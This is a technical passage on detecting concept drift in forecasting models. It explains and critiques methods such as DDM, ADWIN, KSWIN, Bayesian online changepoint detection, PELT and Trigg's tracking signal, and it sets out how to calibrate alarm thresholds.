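Several of the best-known detectors come from classification, where each prediction is simply right or wrong. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After i predictions it computes the share of mistakes so far, p(i), and the standard deviation of that share:

s(i) = √( p(i)·(1 − p(i)) / i )

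DDM also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s at the point where their sum was lowest. It then applies two thresholds:

- The warning level: p(i) + s(i) ≥ p_min + 2·s_min. From here on, DDM starts saving the incoming examples.
- The drift level: p(i) + s(i) ≥ p_min + 3·s_min. DDM raises the alarm, and a new model learns only from the examples since the warning.

If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model. A learner's error rate should fall or stay level while the data remain stable, so a clear rise suggests a change. A fixed forecaster doesn't learn, so its error rate on stable data should stay level.

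The original experiments all concern classification. On artificial data with an abrupt change, a neural network's final error rate fell from 35.1% without DDM to 0.2% with it. On the one dataset with gradual drift, the network's error rate fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although a decision tree's fell from 20.5% to 10.9%.

Another test used half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. For the last day of records, a decision tree had an error rate of 18.7% when trained on all earlier data and 10.4% when trained on the stretch that DDM selected. A day has only 48 half-hours, so the tree made nine mistakes in the first case and five in the second. Over the last week the rates were 23.5% and 19.9%, a smaller gain but on seven times as many predictions.

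Using DDM on a forecaster requires choosing a tolerance and counting every larger error as a mistake. With a tolerance of 2 in the example series, the frozen model makes mistakes in 4.6% of its forecasts before the change and 16% after it. If the change comes after 1,000 stable forecasts, DDM takes about 125 more forecasts to reach the drift level. If it comes after 10,000, DDM takes about 370, because the new mistakes are averaged over a much longer history.

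The tolerance discards information that CUSUM uses. With a tolerance of 2, an error of 2.1 counts the same as one of 20, and an error of 1.9 doesn't count at all. Forecasts that are consistently too low look the same as forecasts that miss on both sides, so a change in the mean and an increase in noise produce the same signal. A fixed tolerance of, say, 50 units can also become too strict as sales grow, if typical errors grow in proportion.

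The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) aims to detect gradual drift better by measuring the number of forecasts between mistakes. In the example, this distance averages 22 forecasts before the change and about 6 after it. EDDM adds the running average distance to twice its running standard deviation, then divides the sum by the highest value that sum has reached. In scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM* gives a warning when this ratio is below 0.95 and signals drift when it is below 0.90.

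The ratio doesn't account for how many distances are in the average. In the example, a thousand stable forecasts produce only about 45 mistakes, so the average distance is uncertain by about 15%, and a fall of 10% can easily be chance. EDDM also gets new data only when a mistake occurs, so it has little data when mistakes are rare. The code notes of Menelaus, another drift detection library, describe EDDM as a method for binary classifiers, which gives no reason to expect it to suit forecasting.

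Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill (2022) proposed ADDM, which uses the size of the errors, in *Autoregressive Based Drift Detection Method*. ADDM treats the squared errors as a time series and fits an autoregressive model with two or more sets of coefficients. The set in use depends on whether an earlier error was above or below a threshold. They report better results than for DDM, ADWIN, KSWIN and Page-Hinkley on six synthetic and five real datasets. They take the estimated threshold to mark the drift point, but it is an error size, not a date. A forecaster that alternates between periods of small and large errors would cross it repeatedly without any lasting change.

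### ADWIN, a window that adjusts its own length

A detector that compares recent errors with older ones needs a window that sets how many errors count as recent. A short window reacts quickly but contains a lot of noise, while a long one reacts late. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) removes the need to choose a length by recomputing it from the data as they arrive (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007, *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*).

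The basic version stores a window of n values between 0 and 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values. Do this at every possible position.
3. For each split, compare the difference between the two averages with a cut threshold.
4. If any difference exceeds its threshold, signal a change and drop values from the old end of the window. Test again until no split exceeds its threshold.

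While nothing changes, the window keeps growing, and the comparisons become more sensitive. The cut threshold is

ε_cut = √( ln(4/δ′) / (2m) ), with m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and δ′ = δ/n.

The quantity m measures how much data supports the comparison. It is always smaller than the length of the shorter part, so a long history cannot make up for a lack of new values. The user sets δ, the accepted risk of a false alarm at each step, and dividing it by n accounts for the many splits tested. Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill incorrectly describe δ as the difference in means that triggers the alarm.

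With δ = 0.002 and two parts of 100 values each, m is 50 and δ′ is 0.00001. The averages must then differ by about 0.36, more than a third of the whole range. With 1,000 values in each part, a difference of about 0.12 is enough.

A forecaster's errors need scaling before ADWIN can use them. Suppose that errors from −5 to 5 in the example series map onto 0 to 1, and errors outside that range are set to 0 or 1. The rise of 1 in the mean error then becomes a rise of 0.1, which is too small to detect even by comparing two parts of 1,000 values each. After 1,000 stable values, ADWIN would need about 4,200 more to detect the rise.

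This form of the threshold is so cautious because it allows for values spread as widely as the range permits. Common implementations use the variance of the window, σ², instead:

ε_cut = √( (2/m)·σ²·ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m))·ln(2/δ′)

In the example, the scaled errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The required difference falls from 0.36 to 0.23 for parts of 100 values, and from 0.12 to 0.04 for parts of 1,000. With 1,000 stable values before the change, ADWIN would now detect it about 200 steps after it happens. That is still far slower than CUSUM, but CUSUM users have to supply the normal mean and the size of shift to look for, while ADWIN estimates both averages from the data.

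Storing every value in a long window and testing every split would take too much memory and computation, so the practical version of ADWIN groups values into buckets, with larger buckets for older data, and tests splits only at their edges. The number of buckets grows with the logarithm of the window's length, so roughly a hundred can summarise a million values. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN*, the class accepts any numeric value, so raw errors don't need scaling, but the guarantee behind the threshold still requires a known range. ADWIN also reacts when the average falls, so anyone who monitors absolute errors should check that accuracy has got worse before acting on an alarm.

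ADWIN can take a long time to detect slow drift, because both parts of the window contain some of it. If the average rises in a straight line across the window, the older and newer parts differ by only half the total rise, wherever the split falls. For example, when a scaled average rises by 0.0001 a step from the start of a new window, ADWIN with the first form of the threshold needs about 2,300 steps to detect the rise, and by then the average has gone up by 0.23. It would detect a sudden jump of 0.23 in about 260 steps, even with only 260 values before the jump. If the slow rise ends early, the total difference may stay too small to detect for thousands of steps.

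### KSWIN and changes in the whole distribution

ADWIN compares averages, so it can miss a change that leaves the average the same. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (Raab, Heusinger and Schleif, 2020) introduced KSWIN, which was developed for a streaming classifier and compares entire distributions. KSWIN stores the last n values and uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the r newest with r values drawn at random from the rest.

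For any number x, each sample has a certain share of values at or below x. The test finds the x at which these two shares differ most. Calling that largest difference D, the detector raises an alarm if

D > √( −ln(α) / r )

where α is the significance level of the test. Raab and colleagues use r = 30, because they expect larger samples to make the test too sensitive on a long stream, and they lower α to 0.0001 to allow for repeated testing. D must then exceed 0.55. In practice this means a gap of at least 17 of the 30 values.

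That threshold is high for the example series. The true largest difference between normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 is 0.38. So even when all 30 recent errors come from after the change, KSWIN raises an alarm only if chance pushes the observed difference above the threshold. A sample of about 63 would lower the threshold to 0.38. KSWIN can in principle detect a doubling of the noise, but this is even harder because the largest difference is only 0.16, and the threshold falls that low only with samples of more than 350.

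KSWIN also has limited time to detect a change. A window of 100 values contains only new data 100 steps after a sudden shift. Both samples then come from the new process, so KSWIN can no longer detect the shift. Slow drift is also hard to detect because even the oldest values in the window are recent. Because one sample is random, two runs on identical data can produce different alarms.

Raab and colleagues point out that the detector can miss recurring drift, because if the process switches back and forth within the window, the random sample may happen to match the newest values. They worry less about false alarms, because each alarm in their system replaces the model with one trained on recent data, which they argue does no harm. But retraining on 30 recent values could do a lot of harm to a forecaster that learned from years of data.

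Raab and colleagues designed KSWIN to monitor a model's inputs, although Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill list it among the detectors that monitor errors. Raab and colleagues test each input separately and assume that every change in the relation between inputs and target comes with a change in the inputs. In the earlier shop example, a KSWIN detector on the price alone would not have detected the new competitor's effect on sales. Separate tests would also miss a change in which two inputs stop moving together but each keeps its usual distribution. Applying KSWIN to forecast errors avoids the assumption about inputs but requires waiting for the true values.

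### Bayesian online changepoint detection

The detectors described so far give a yes or no answer. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead computes a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last change. The method assumes that the data fall into segments, that the values within a segment are independent draws from one distribution, and that each new segment's parameters are independent of the previous ones.

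The user chooses a hazard q, the probability of a change at any given step. A constant hazard of 1/250 means that segments last 250 steps on average. The user also chooses a model for the values within a segment. For the example errors, this could be a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose prior distribution has mean 0 and variance 4.

Write w(t, u) for the weight on a run length of u at time t, and p(x(t) | u) for the probability (strictly, the density) of the new value x(t) given the last u values. Each step works as follows:

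1. For every run length u, predict the new value from the last u values only. If their average is a, the prediction in the example has mean 4u·a/(4u + 1) and variance 1 + 4/(4u + 1). A run length of zero gives a wide prediction with variance 5, because nothing is known yet about the new segment.
2. Let each run grow by one step: w(t, u+1) = (1 − q) · w(t−1, u) · p(x(t) | u).
3. Allow for a change, which sets the run length to zero: w(t, 0) = q · Σ w(t−1, u) · p(x(t) | u), with the sum over all u.
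4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they become probabilities.

Suppose c rises after the errors have been stable for a long time. Long run lengths predict a mean near 0, while the run length that began at the change soon predicts a mean near 1. New errors therefore shift probability towards the short run length. A change at one particular step starts with odds of 1 to 249, and it takes about 14 errors on average to make those odds even. Some probability also goes to changes at neighbouring steps, so the total probability of a recent change is slightly higher than the odds for a single step suggest.

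One usable rule is to raise an alarm when short runs have a high combined probability, for example when run lengths below 20 have a combined probability above one half. The probability of a run length of zero doesn't work as a signal when the hazard is constant. The weight in step 3 is then always q times the total weight of all the runs, so this probability stays at q whatever the data.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal mining disasters. The estimated run lengths dropped at visible jumps in the well data. The Dow Jones model had a fixed mean of zero and a variance that could change, so the method can detect changes in noise if the user builds them into the model. In these demonstrations, Adams and MacKay did not count false alarms, measure detection delay, or test when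 to retrain a forecaster.

Memory and computing time per step grow with the number of values observed so far, because every possible run length needs its own weight and summary. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the longest run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. Memory and time per step then depend on the typical segment length.

The assumptions cause problems when drift is slow or temporary. A slow drift has no clear boundary between segments, so the method may split it into several short ones or place the change late. After a temporary change such as the 2020 lockdown, the method treats the return to normal as an entirely new segment because it does not store the earlier parameters.

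### PELT, which divides a stored series

PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) finds any number of changes at once in a series that has already been stored. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced it in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. The user chooses a measure C of the misfit within a segment, such as the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, and a penalty β for each change. PELT then divides the series so that the total of misfit and penalties is as low as possible. Without the penalty, the total would be lowest with every value in its own segment.

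Trying every division would take far too long, so PELT builds up the answer one value at a time. If F(s) is the lowest total for the first s values, then

F(s) = min over t < s of [ F(t) + C(y(t+1), …, y(s)) + β ], with F(0) = −β.

Here t is the position of the last change before s. PELT speeds this up by discarding any t for which F(t) + C(y(t+1), …, y(s)) is greater than F(s). Such a t can never again be the best position for the last change. (For some other costs, the rule includes an extra constant.)

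With the values 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 and a penalty of 5, the first three values need no change, so F(1), F(2) and F(3) are all zero. At the fourth value, a single segment would give a total of 12, while a change after the third value adds only the penalty, so F(4) = 5. Positions 0, 1 and 2 now give 7, 10.7 and 8 in the pruning rule. All three exceed 5, so PELT drops them. At the fifth value, it considers only positions 3 and 4, and it keeps the change after the third value.

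In this example, PELT marked a change based on a single 4, which could have been an outlier. A minimum segment length prevents this but delays detection.

The penalty controls how easily PELT finds changes. One common choice is p·ln(n), where n is the length of the series and p is the number of parameters that a change adds. In the example, counting the new mean and the position of the change gives p = 2. With this penalty and 1,000 stable errors before the rise, PELT finds the rise about 14 errors after it begins. This delay is close to the Bayesian method's, but PELT detects the change only when someone reruns it on the stored errors.

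Killick and colleagues prove that PELT runs in the "linear time" of its name only under certain conditions, including that the number of changes grows in proportion to the length of the series. If a forecaster's log covers years with hardly any change, PELT may be able to prune little, and in the worst case its computing time grows with the square of the log's length. That is seldom a problem for a daily series, but it could be for one with a value every second.

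In *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection and Model Adaptation* (2025), Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues used PELT to choose the data for retraining. They forecast hourly electricity use in an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from 2018 to 2020, and a synthetic interest rate with inserted changes. PELT searched for changes in the inputs, such as past values and rolling averages. They then compared a model trained from scratch on the data after the last change with one trained on the whole history. The two forecasting methods were a small neural network and Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs.

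| Data | Model | MAE, whole history | MAE, after last change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office electricity | Neural network | 0.2438 | 0.1777 | 27% |
| | Lasso | 0.4182 | 0.1346 | 68% |
| Synthetic interest rate | Neural network | 0.2931 | 0.1636 | 44% |
| | Lasso | 0.3357 | 0.2284 | 32% |

In the detailed results, the neural network reduced MAE on the real data by 27%, not the 44% reported in the abstract. The 44% reduction was on the synthetic data. The abstract also reports that the network increased R², the share of variance that the model explains, by 39% on the real data, but that figure matches the Lasso model's result on the electricity data.

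The Lasso results are also hard to interpret because the retrained version received extra inputs, including more past values and calendar variables. These inputs may account for some or all of its improvement. The neural network is the fairer comparison, and its results suggest that leaving out old data helped on both series.

Pawar and colleagues did not compare PELT with a simpler rule, such as training on the most recent six months, so their results don't show that PELT was necessary. Although they refer to "selective retraining", each experiment refits the model only once, before a fixed test period, with no stream of alarms to act on. The study therefore provides evidence about which data to train on, but little about when to retrain.

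### The detectors side by side

| Detector | Input | Memory | Main assumptions | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Signed errors, or another number with a known normal mean | One sum for each direction | The normal mean and spread are known | Shifts smaller than k; changes that leave the mean error at zero |
| Page-Hinkley | As for CUSUM, but with an unknown mean | A sum for each direction, a running average and a count | A long stable period comes first | Changes soon after a restart; slow drift |
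| DDM | Right or wrong | Share of mistakes, count and lowest level so far | Outcomes are independent, with a steady error rate | Size and direction of errors; slow to react after a long stable period |
| EDDM | Right or wrong | Average and spread of distances between mistakes, and their maximum | There are enough mistakes for a reliable average | Size and direction of errors; changes while mistakes are rare |
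| ADWIN | Numbers scaled to 0–1 | A window compressed into buckets | Values are independent and have a known range | Small shifts; slow drift; changes that leave the average the same |
| KSWIN | One variable at a time | The last n values | Values are independent; the old part of the window represents the old process | Moderate shifts when r is small; slow drift; rapid switching; changes in how variables relate |
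| Bayesian online detection | Numbers with a probability model | A weight and summary for each run length | Segments are separate, and the model and hazard are about right | Slow drift; changes that the model leaves out |
| PELT | A stored series | The whole series | Segments are separate, and the penalty is suitable | Very recent changes; slow drift, which it turns into steps |

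## Choosing the signal to monitor and setting the alarm threshold

Most of the examples so far used independent, signed one-step errors with a known spread. Few real forecasters produce errors like that. Whoever sets up the monitoring must choose which signal to give the detector and how high to set the threshold, and a bad choice of either can make a good detector useless.

### Signed errors, squared errors and their products

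The table shows how far the average of each of four signals moves after three changes to the example series, in units of that signal's standard deviation before the change. In the last column, the long-run mean stays the same.

| One-step signal | c rises by 1 | Noise doubles in size | Coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
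| Absolute error | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Product of two consecutive errors | 1.0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Signed errors are the natural signal for bias. *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors* (Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov, 2025) shows that the mean squared error rises by the increase in noise variance plus the square of the bias, so either could cause an alarm based on squared errors. If the signed errors show no shift, extra noise is the more likely cause, and wider prediction intervals will help more than refitting.

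Neither signal is much use when the coefficient falls. The errors then tend to alternate in sign, so the product of consecutive errors is negative on average. Monitoring that product takes one multiplication per step. Products and squares have more extreme values than the errors themselves, so they need their own thresholds.

Squared and absolute errors also change with the level of the series. In *Switching Scheme*, Baier, Kellner and colleagues (2020) trained several models on hourly taxi demand in New York and left them unchanged from 2011 to mid-2018. The models' RMSE fell after 2014, but only because demand was falling. Relative to demand, the errors kept growing. A detector on squared errors would have missed the decay. Dividing errors by the level avoids this, but it gives quiet hours a strong influence because a small miss is then a large percentage of demand.

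Some forecasters, such as exponential smoothing, correct a bias before a detector can find it. Missing the bias then matters little, because the forecasts have recovered. A change in variance still shows up in the squared errors. In one series that Grundy and colleagues simulated, their detector found such a change after seven steps.

### The raw series and the inputs

Monitoring the series itself requires no forecasts, but it does require removing the seasonal pattern first, usually by subtracting the value from one season earlier. This subtraction turns a permanent jump into a temporary one. With daily data and a weekly season, the differences are high for seven days and then return to zero, because both values now come from the new level. A steady trend becomes a constant, and differencing a second time removes it.

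The raw series also changes for reasons that the forecaster already handles. When the shop in the earlier example raised its price, sales fell and the forecasts fell with them. A detector monitoring sales would have triggered an alarm even though the model was still correct.

Grundy and colleagues generally found changes sooner in the errors of a fitted time-series model than in the raw values of simulated seasonal data. The comparison was biased towards the errors, though, because the detector on raw values had no seasonal adjustment and so overestimated the normal spread. Baier and colleagues did adjust for seasonality. They ran two detectors on forecast errors and two on differenced demand, and retrained the model after every alarm. Average sMAPE was between 11.01% and 11.04% for all four, against 11.35% without retraining. The number of retrainings ranged from 10 to 36, so the choice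 of detector affected how often the model was retrained much more than its accuracy.

Monitoring forecast errors has a clearer advantage when a model takes a long time to refit. Grundy and colleagues monitored a monthly model of hospital admissions for gallstones in England, using three years of its errors to set the threshold. The detector using squared errors raised an alarm two months after a change in trend, and the one using signed errors did so after four months. A method that fits a new seasonal model after each possible change would have needed at least 24 months of new data. In their other application, they had only the forecast errors for a Royal Mail delivery office. Both detectors raised an alarm on 2 December 2020, at the start of the Christmas peak. They wanted to detect the start of the peak, but in ordinary monitoring an alarm about Christmas would be a nuisance.

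Inputs such as price or temperature can be monitored without waiting for true values, but many input changes do no harm. *DriftGuard*, a system for supply-chain forecasting, combines four signals to limit alarms from harmless changes: rolling RMSE, the inputs, a cumulative sum, and a neural network trained on errors from stable periods. It raises an alarm only when at least three signals agree. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that this caught 98% of drifts, with a 3% false positive rate and a median delay of five days. However, a real change that affects only one or two signals never triggers an alarm.

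### Trigg's tracking signal

Inventory planners had a cheap monitor for bias decades before the literature on concept drift. In 1964 D. W. Trigg proposed dividing a smoothed error by a smoothed absolute error:

E(t) = a·e(t) + (1 − a)·E(t−1)

M(t) = a·|e(t)| + (1 − a)·M(t−1)

T(t) = E(t) / M(t)

The ratio T lies between −1 and 1 and is close to 1 when nearly all recent errors are positive. With a = 0.1, it averages zero before c rises in the example series, passes 0.5 about seven steps after the rise, and settles near 0.86. If the noise doubles instead, E and M grow in proportion and T soon behaves as before. T is therefore insensitive to a lasting change in noise, and the same limit can serve series of very different sizes. An older variant by R. G. Brown divides the plain sum of all errors by M. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes a signal of this kind in inventory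 software, which sends the planner a message when the signal exceeds a limit.

Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* sets the limit for Trigg's signal at 0.5 when a = 0.1 and 0.74 when a = 0.2. The right limit also depends on the forecaster. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, simulated series forecast by exponential smoothing and chose limits that gave a false alarm every 100 steps on average. With a = 0.1, the limit for Trigg's signal was 0.466 when the forecaster's own smoothing constant was 0.1, and 0.362 when it was 0.3. The table gives the average number of steps to detect a jump in level.

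| Jump, in standard deviations | Brown, constant 0.1 | Trigg, constant 0.1 | Brown, constant 0.3 | Trigg, constant 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 | 23.7 | 78.8 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Trigg's signal is slow to detect small jumps because an exponential smoothing forecast adapts to the new level. As it adapts, the errors shrink, and the smoothed error returns towards zero before it reaches the limit. The plain sum of the errors does not fall back in this way. This weakness matters less for a frozen model that stores the old level, because its forecasts never adapt.

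Later studies disagree with Gardner's preference for the sum. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found the smoothed signal substantially better under its own criteria, and warned that published limits can give false alarm rates far from the stated ones. *The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring* compared methods by their probability of early detection on an autocorrelated process. A chart that checks each value separately did best, perhaps because the first error after a jump is the largest when the forecaster adapts.

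Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, tested both signals on 47,982 monthly series, and searched again for a model form after each alarm or after eight reviews without one. With a = 0.2 and a limit of 0.6, Trigg's signal led to about nine searches per series in 36 reviews, and the forecasts were no more accurate than with nine searches on a fixed schedule. That limit is lower than Baylor's 0.74, so many of the alarms were probably false. Katz also points to the restart after each search, when the first error sets both E and M. The ratio then begins at 1 or −1, and three errors of the same sign are enough for an alarm. Gardner avoided this by starting E at zero and M at its expected value.

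### Feedback delay

The true value for time t completes only the forecast issued at t − H. With hourly data and a 96-step horizon, the newest complete score is therefore for a forecast issued four days ago. The same delay makes it harder to update the model. Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, found that the MSE of neural forecasters was on average 107% higher when they learned from the newest complete forecast than when they learned from the full outcome of the forecast issued one step earlier, which would not yet be known in practice.

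*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2026) presents PILOT, a system that waits until the actual values for all 96 steps of a forecast have arrived, then averages the signed, absolute and squared errors over those steps. A small neural network uses the last 24 sets of averages, along with running averages of past errors, to predict whether the error is about to rise.

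In the example series, the signed error averaged over a 96-step forecast has a standard deviation of 0.49 before the change. Ten steps after c rises, only ten of the 96 true values in the newest complete forecast come from after the change, and the average has moved by 0.33. The average takes about 33 steps to move three standard deviations, whereas the cumulative sum of one-step errors needs about ten. By step 96 the average has moved almost ten standard deviations, so it gives a late but very clear signal.

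But we can monitor errors before all of a forecast's true values have arrived. Each new true value gives an error for 96 forecasts, one from each of the last 96 origins, so we get one new error at every horizon from 1 to 96 steps. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026) groups errors by target in this way to correct the later forecasts of a frozen model. *TEFL* (2026) also corrects forecasts, and found the complete set of delayed errors more useful than a selection such as the one-step errors. That result is about correction, so it doesn't show which errors are best for detecting drift.

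For a level shift in this series, long-horizon errors provide no more evidence per step than one-step errors, and their bias takes longer to build up. After c rises, the mean ten-step error settles at 4.46, compared with 1 for the mean one-step error. But neighbouring ten-step errors share most of their noise, so the standard deviation of their average over a long run is also 4.46 times as large. The two effects cancel exactly at every horizon.

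This argument assumes that one correctly specified equation produces the whole forecast. Many neural forecasters have a separate output for each step of the horizon, and the later outputs can fail while the first stays accurate, for instance if the newest observation reflects most of a change in the daily pattern. A sensible compromise is to monitor both one-step errors and errors at the horizon used for decisions, such as the lead time for ordering stock.

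### Estimating the error before the true values arrive

Two models trained on different data tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Tiittanen, Oikarinen and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating regression errors without ground truth values*, use this disagreement to estimate the error of a regression model. For two linear models f and f′, fitted to independent samples of sizes n and n′, they prove that approximately

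E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − f′(x))²] / (1 + n/n′) + σ²

where σ² is the noise variance. With samples of equal size, the expected squared error is half the expected squared disagreement plus the noise.

In practice, their method trains the main model on all the training data and several simpler models on overlapping segments of it. With 15 data points, for example, the segments could cover points 1–6, 4–9, 7–12 and 10–15. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the samples are no longer independent and the main model may not be linear, but growing disagreement between the models still suggests that the inputs have moved away from the training data. Inputs that the models don't use have no effect on this disagreement. That is an advantage over monitoring the inputs directly, which Tiittanen and colleagues say leads to many false alarms.

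The method cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and target if the inputs stay the same, as they did when the competitor opened near the shop. In the example series, the inputs do change, because they are past values of the series. Suppose two copies of the forecaster were each trained on a separate set of 200 values. After c rises and the series settles, their mean squared disagreement grows from 0.02 to 0.11, a noticeable increase. But the formula then estimates the MSE at about 1.06, while the true MSE is about 2. Disagreement can therefore serve as an early warning until the true values arrive, but it cannot replace them.

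### False alarms against detection delay

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The average run length measures both effects. It is the average number of steps until a detector raises an alarm, and it should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values for a two-sided cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5:

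| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.57 |

A false alarm can come well before the average of 465 steps. The chance of one is roughly the same at every step, so about one detector in five gives a false alarm within the first 100 steps.

With a thousand stable series, the same setting produces about two false alarms per step (1000/465). Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and adds little delay. For k = 0.5, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives e^b − b − 1 steps between false alarms and a delay of about 2(b − 1) steps in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, where b is the threshold plus 1.166.

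| Threshold | Steps between false alarms, one series | False alarms per step, 1,000 series | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 470 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 9,600 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 71,000 | 0.01 | 20 |

Raising the alarm threshold from 5 to 10 doubles the detection delay and makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. These figures depend on the errors being normally distributed. False alarms will be more common if large errors occur more often than they would under a normal distribution.

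The number of simultaneous alarms is also informative. With a threshold of 5 and a thousand independent series, ten or more false alarms in one step would occur less than once in 10,000 steps. Real series are affected by the same holidays and weather, so their false alarms cluster, but a sudden burst is still usually worth investigating before examining the series individually.

Grundy and colleagues instead set the threshold so that a stable series has a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Across a thousand stable series, about 50 would still give a false alarm at some point. To keep the chance at 5%, the threshold has to rise over time, so later changes take longer to detect.

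The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a missed change would do, so no formula can determine it. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue in *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy* that the usual tests put so much weight on avoiding false alarms that they often miss real breakdowns in small samples. They developed a procedure for the Bank of England that accounts for the policy consequences of a missed break. The consequences of acting on a false alarm also matter, since a person can dismiss one in a minute, while an automatic trigger may use up its retraining budget responding to noise.

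### When errors depend on one another

All these run lengths assume independent errors. Errors from forecasts more than one step ahead overlap, so they are dependent even if the model is perfect. One-step errors are dependent when the model has missed part of the pattern. For example, a model that ignores weekdays may forecast too low every Monday.

Positive dependence makes averages less reliable. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, errors two steps apart 0.25, and so on, the variance of a long average is

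1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3

times what independence implies. A cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5 then gives a false alarm every few dozen steps instead of every 465. To restore the old rate, the threshold must more than double, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation grows from 10 steps to roughly 25.

A model can be nearly as accurate as possible and still make correlated errors. If the frozen model in the example had learned a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 0.8, its one-step MSE would be only 11% higher. The correlation between neighbouring errors would be only 0.26, but it would fade so slowly as the errors got further apart that the variance of a long average would be 3.6 times what it would be if the errors were independent. For the ten-step errors of the correct model, this variance is about 7 times the value for independent errors.

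One remedy is to model the correlation between successive errors and monitor what remains. If that correlation is 0.5, the detector would monitor e(t) − 0.5·e(t−1), which is free of the dependence, so the published thresholds apply again. The subtraction also removes half of any lasting bias. A shift of one standard deviation in the original errors becomes 0.58 of the new series' smaller standard deviation, and the usual cumulative sum takes about 28 steps to detect it.

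Another remedy is to avoid the overlap. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) scores forecasts in successive batches of H steps, so different batches share no target values, and looks for breaks in the losses. With a 96-step horizon, however, each lead time gets only one new score every 96 steps.

Block resampling sets the threshold by simulation, without transforming the errors. It cuts errors from a stable period into blocks, draws blocks at random and joins them into long artificial series. Running the detector on these series at different thresholds shows how often each threshold gives false alarms. Each block preserves the dependence between its errors, but every join interrupts it, so the blocks should be several times longer than the dependence lasts.

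If the stable period is long enough, it is even simpler to run the detector on the real errors and count the false alarms. But at one false alarm every 465 steps, observing ten takes about 4,650 steps, and even then the estimated rate could easily be off by a third. Pooling many similar series makes the estimate more precise.

### A calibration procedure

1. Decide how many false alarms people can check. One a week across 1,000 daily series means 7,000 steps between false alarms on each series. If each series has several detectors, they must share that allowance.
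2. Choose the signals. Signed one-step errors are a good default for bias. Add squared errors if prediction intervals matter, and errors at a longer horizon if decisions depend on it.
3. Collect errors from a stable period after the training data end. Errors on the training data are usually too small. Plot them, and set aside holidays and other known exceptions.
4. Subtract the mean of these errors and divide by their standard deviation. Use as many as possible. With 100 independent errors, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations, and JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart* shows that this alone cuts the run length from 465 to 349.
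5. Check the correlation between errors at several distances, including one season apart. If it is clearly above zero, fit an autoregression and monitor what remains, or keep the errors and rely on the next step.
6. Build a few thousand artificial series by block resampling. Run the detector on each, and raise the threshold until the average time to a false alarm reaches the target.
7. Add the smallest shift worth detecting to the same artificial series and measure the delay. If it is too long, allow more false alarms or try another signal.
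8. Run the detector on a stable stretch that played no part in the calibration. If it gives far more alarms than expected, look for dependence or a seasonal pattern that the earlier steps missed.
9. Repeat the calibration after every retraining, because the new model's errors will have a different mean, spread and dependence.

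## Deciding whether an alarm justifies action

A well-calibrated detector can show that forecast errors no longer behave as they did, but not that a new model would now forecast better. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), research on drift detection has focused on whether drift occurred, and much less on whether acting on an alarm is worth the resources it takes. A few studies do examine this tradeoff, mostly with classification experiments.

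### Real changes that a new model would not fix

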